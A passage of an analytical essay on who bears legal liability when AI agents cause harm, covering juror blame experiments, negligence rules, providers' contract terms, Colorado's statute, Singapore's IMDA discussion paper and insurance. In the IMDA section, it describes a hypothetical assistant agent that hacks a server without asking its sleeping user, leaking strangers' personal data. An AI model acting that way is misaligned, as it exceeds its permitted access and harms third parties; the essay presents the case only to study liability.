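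In a further study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that the AI system gave the instructions and a person carried them out, which is much closer to a recommendation. Participants saw the person as the greater cause, even when the AI system had told the person to hack the accounts. A doctor who follows an agent's advice might therefore attract more blame than the agent. The comparison is unfair to her, though, because the dose on her screen looked reasonable, while anyone knows that hacking a bank is wrong.

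Carro and Lagnado also added the developer to the story. Participants considered the developer a major cause despite its distance from the harm. They then saw the user as less of a cause, but did not see the AI system as less of one. If the patient sues only the doctor and the hospital, jurors may hear little about the company that built the agent, and may therefore blame the doctor more.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment included the company throughout, and some blame still shifted to users and victims. The two results are compatible, because when shares must add up to 100, giving one party more blame leaves less for the others, which isn't true of separate ratings. A juror who thinks the company, the editor and the software were all largely to blame can rate all three high on separate scales, but can't give each a large share on a verdict form that must total 100.

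### What the victim of a $100,000 loss recovers

Most American states use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If both the company and the editor can pay, the novelist recovers $90,000 when the company takes on the agent's whole share, $88,000 when the shares are scaled up, and $75,000 under the 25-30-45 division. If the court had left 15% with the software, he would also have recovered $75,000, because nobody would have paid that part, just as if it had been assigned to a defendant with no money.

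The outcome also depends on who bears the loss when a defendant can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim loses whatever share a defendant can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything she is owed from any defendant who is at fault, and that defendant has to try to recover the others' shares from them. Some states compromise and apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault.

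| Fault of novelist, company and editor | Several liability | Joint and several liability | Joint and several liability from 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

In the last column, the company's share falls by only eight points from the first row to the second, but that drop costs the novelist $43,000. Eight points is well within the range of inconsistency in individual participants' own answers.

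A few states, including Maryland, still follow contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. The novelist would get nothing under any of the three divisions. The rule is harshest on a victim whom jurors first thought blameless. If they moved 1% of the fault from the agent to the patient because they decided she should have mentioned her weak kidneys, she would lose her whole claim.

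Nguyen and colleagues found that few jurors who knew about such a rule adjusted the shares to get around it. Among participants who learned of a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only the smoother rules. Across all the groups combined, answers shifted slightly in the victims' favour, by about four percentage points.

The participants who did cross a threshold never mentioned the money. One cut the novelist's share from 20% to zero after learning about contributory negligence, reasoning that he couldn't have foreseen what the editor would do. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it pay the editor's share too. This participant assumed the company had promised to keep manuscripts safe, which the story didn't mention.

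Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They note that Nevada and Oregon, which otherwise limit defendants to their own shares, make exceptions for toxic waste. They also note that when several businesses are liable for the same damage, the EU's new product liability directive holds them all jointly responsible. They think jurors would rarely invent fault to make a rich company pay. Their figures support this, although real jurors might be more tempted to do so after a week in a room with an injured person.

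The proposal would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. It would not help the victims in the 23 answers where blame shifted to them alone, because a victim's own share is deducted before anyone pays. It could also make a small company that was 5% at fault pay for nearly the whole loss, a drawback that Nguyen and colleagues accept.

If the doctor is a hospital employee, the hospital already has to pay for her share as well as its own, so the patient loses nothing when blame shifts from the agent to the doctor. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania court added an employee's 19% to the employer's 45%, and the 64% total was enough for joint and several liability in that state. But the doctor could still lose her reputation over the agent's mistake, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

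### "Solely responsible"

A verdict doesn't always determine who pays, because companies often settle that between themselves in advance. The law firm Dickinson Wright quotes a big AI provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. The firm doesn't name the provider, but the description fits Meta. According to The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, the terms Meta introduced on 30 October 2026 place responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use its Facebook page or WhatsApp Business account, and has to leave if it objects.

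Other companies use similar wording for different purposes. The coding platform Replit makes users solely responsible for checking whether its AI output is accurate, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks online terms. The software company Docker goes further, PromptArmor reports, and disclaims liability for anything an agent does, whether or not anyone authorised it or could have foreseen it. The bank Chase holds whoever deploys an agent responsible even when the agent exceeds the authority it was given. These contracts reverse Hobbes's rule that people answer only for what they have authorised.

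Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave most of the risk of a wrong recommendation with the customer, though they don't contain the words "solely responsible". If the hospital had built its dosing agent on one of Anthropic's models, the hospital would have to judge whether the output suited its purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic supplies the output "as is" and doesn't promise that it is accurate. With some exceptions, neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in fees over the previous 12 months, and neither owes anything for indirect losses such as lost profits.

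If the hospital had paid $40,000 in fees and then owed the patient $500,000, it could recover at most $40,000 from Anthropic, even if it proved that the model's error caused the harm. The cap wouldn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract, so she could still sue Anthropic directly.

The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to defend someone against other people's claims and cover the resulting losses. Anthropic indemnifies its customers against intellectual property claims, but not injury claims. In return, customers indemnify Anthropic against claims related to the data they put in or to uses that Anthropic forbids. If the patient sued Anthropic, the company might therefore ask the hospital to pay, arguing that her claim related to the medical record the hospital had supplied. The wording also leaves room for the hospital to answer that the claim was about what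 the model did with the record, and that the indemnity doesn't cover claims arising from Anthropic's own violations of law.

Reworked reports that every major enterprise AI provider disclaims accuracy and that contracts typically cap liability at 12 months' fees. English law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into these contracts, but Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that this duty covers how the supplier develops the agent and doesn't guarantee its output. Suppliers often replace even this duty with a promise to follow good industry practice.

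There is a reasonable argument for limiting the provider's liability. A company that charges a few cents for an answer can't tell whether a customer wants a poem or a drug dose, and if it were liable for everything, it might refuse to serve hospitals. But this doesn't justify making the customer pay for a fault that only the provider could have found. Reworked also argues that these terms made more sense when a person reviewed every output before acting on it.

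Customers sometimes get better terms. OpenAI revised the terms of its new ChatGPT Business Hub on 18 November 2026, within hours of questions from a journalist, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. Lawyers had worried that businesses were giving up unrelated claims, such as those for copyright infringement. The new version is narrower, but businesses still give up certain claims that arise from their own agents. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, points out that a company selling an agent built on someone else's model can accept duties that the model's maker doesn't. A hospital with a large budget could insist on such duties, but a corner shop probably couldn't.

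### Colorado's division

Colorado has decided part of this question in a statute that will replace the state's earlier AI Act on 1 January 2027. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the statute covers lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that automated tools materially influenced. In those lawsuits, courts will divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

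Suppose an employer's AI recruitment agent marks down older applicants. The developer trained it on biased records, and the employer ignored two complaints. A court might put 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the employer. The software gets no share. If a term in the developer's contract with the employer makes the employer "solely responsible", a rejected applicant still has her claim against the developer, because she never agreed to that term.

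The rule seems sensible, but it requires courts to assign precise shares of fault without providing a way to measure them. It also covers only discrimination, so it wouldn't apply to the patient's overdose.

### A class at midnight

IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) examines what happens to people who have no contract with anyone involved. It reports the views of more than 20 Singapore lawyers, academics and officials. Most thought contract law and negligence could deal with many cases, but that victims would find it hard to prove their case.

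The paper tests this with an invented case, which The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* summarises. A woman tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, leaking other people's personal information in the process. The agent's written reasoning shows it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

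The people whose data leaked could sue for negligence, but they would need to show that somebody should have foreseen the harm. IMDA explains that a defendant generally must have been able to foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it came about. A company that gives an agent access to personal data can foresee a leak, even if it never imagined a break-in over a fitness class. Merely knowing that something may go wrong is too general, as it was for the hospital's committee. Some of the group therefore went too far when they argued that everyone who builds or uses an agent accepts the risk that it will behave unpredictably, because everyone now knows that agents do.

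Proof is a greater obstacle, because the fault might lie in the user's instruction, the assistant's safety rules or the model's training, and the evidence belongs to several companies. IMDA's group therefore also considered strict liability. In one version, a single company would compensate the victims first and then recover money from whichever others were at fault, so the victims would no longer have to pay for the dispute between the companies.

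In the Business Times article, the chief technology officer of Singapore's GovTech agency argues that strict liability removes the incentive to test, because a company that tested its agent thoroughly has the same exposure as one that shipped something half-finished. But a well-tested agent should cause fewer accidents. Suppose $20,000 of testing cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million leak from 5% to 1%. The company's expected payments fall from $50,000 to $10,000, so the testing pays for itself. The objection is stronger when a company has too little money to pay for a leak anyway, or when its insurance premium doesn't depend on its testing.

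### The party who can best prevent the harm

If one company has to pay first, someone must choose which. A popular choice is the one that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The idea is that a party that must pay for a harm will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than paying.

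*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents an economic model of a company whose agents work inside users' accounts on other companies' platforms. Some of the harm from an unsafe agent falls on the platform and on strangers, so the company gains only part of the benefit of making the agent safer and spends too little on safety. The model assumes this division of harm rather than measuring it, so it can explain why companies might neglect safety but not how much they do.

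The dosing agent shows how hard it can be to identify the best-placed party. Suppose the developer could make the agent check the date of every kidney result for $40,000, or a pharmacist in each hospital could make the same check by hand for $200 a month. If 50 hospitals use the agent for five years, checking by hand costs $600,000, so the developer is much better placed. If only three hospitals use it for five years, checking by hand costs $36,000, so the hospitals are slightly better placed. The answer depends on how many hospitals use the agent, which has nothing to do with how the patient was hurt.

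IMDA's group disagreed about this too. Some thought that model developers should guard only against general risks, such as invented facts, because they can't anticipate every use, and that deployers should handle the dangers specific to their field. Others replied that developers have the most control over how a model behaves. Both are right about different precautions, because a hospital can't retrain the model and the model's developer doesn't know which wards treat patients with weak kidneys.

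One reply is that the choice hardly matters, because the companies can move the cost by contract. If the law makes the hospital pay, the hospital can offer the developer money to add the date check. This works when both sides can bargain and know about the problem. It fails when one side writes the terms and the other can only accept them, and the risk then goes to the party least able to refuse it. IMDA's group expected this would often be the consumer, who may understand the risk least.

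Making one party pay for everything also weakens the others' reasons to be careful. If the developer paid for every overdose, the hospital would save money by dropping its checks. It is better to apply the principle to each precaution separately. The developer should pay if it left out a cheap date check, the hospital if it ignored a warning about weak kidneys, and the doctor if she didn't read a result that was in front of her. When several of them failed, a court must still divide fault, but it can do so by comparing the precautions each one missed, without assigning the agent a share.

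The principle is most useful for showing who should not be blamed. The patient could not have checked the agent, and the people whose data leaked didn't know the agent existed, so none of the blame jurors first gave to the software should shift to the patient or to them.

### Paying for accidents in advance

Sometimes an injury occurs even though nobody neglected an easy precaution, as when a dietitian's note caused an error that a careful trial had missed. Insurance can pay for such an injury without anyone being found at fault. In *Escola v. Coca Cola* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning fits most companies that train and deploy AI.

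Suppose 50 hospitals use the dosing agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of an unforeseeable injury that costs $500,000. Each hospital's expected cost is $5,000 a year. For a hospital that makes 24,000 recommendations a year, that is about 21 cents per recommendation, before the insurer's expenses and profit. Patients and taxpayers would hardly notice this cost, but a patient who lost her hearing would be left with a serious loss if nobody compensated her.

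Insurance works best when accidents are independent, and those caused by AI agents may not be. If all 50 hospitals run the same model, one bad update could injure a patient in each of them in the same week. The insurer would then owe $25 million, which is a hundred years of expected claims at the rate it had assumed. To cover that risk, it would have to charge more, hold large reserves or limit what it paid for a single fault. It would also have few past claims from which to estimate the 1% rate.

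The other worry is that insured people take less care. An insurer can reduce this by making the hospital pay the first part of each claim, or by charging less if the hospital tests the agent and checks patients with weak kidneys. Incentives also depend on who buys the policy. If the developer buys it, the price depends on how safe the agent is overall, and a hospital with poor checks can benefit from other hospitals' care. If each hospital buys its own, the price can reflect that hospital's checks, but the developer has less reason to fix the model unless the insurer can recover money from the developer.

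An insurer that covers many hospitals could also notice faults that no single hospital would. One misread note looks like a fluke to a single hospital, but three similar claims from three hospitals suggest a pattern, and the insurer could require the developer to fix the fault before renewing any policy. This would depend on hospitals reporting errors that hurt nobody, which they may be reluctant to do if it raises their premiums. Charging hospitals less if they report near misses would encourage them to do so.
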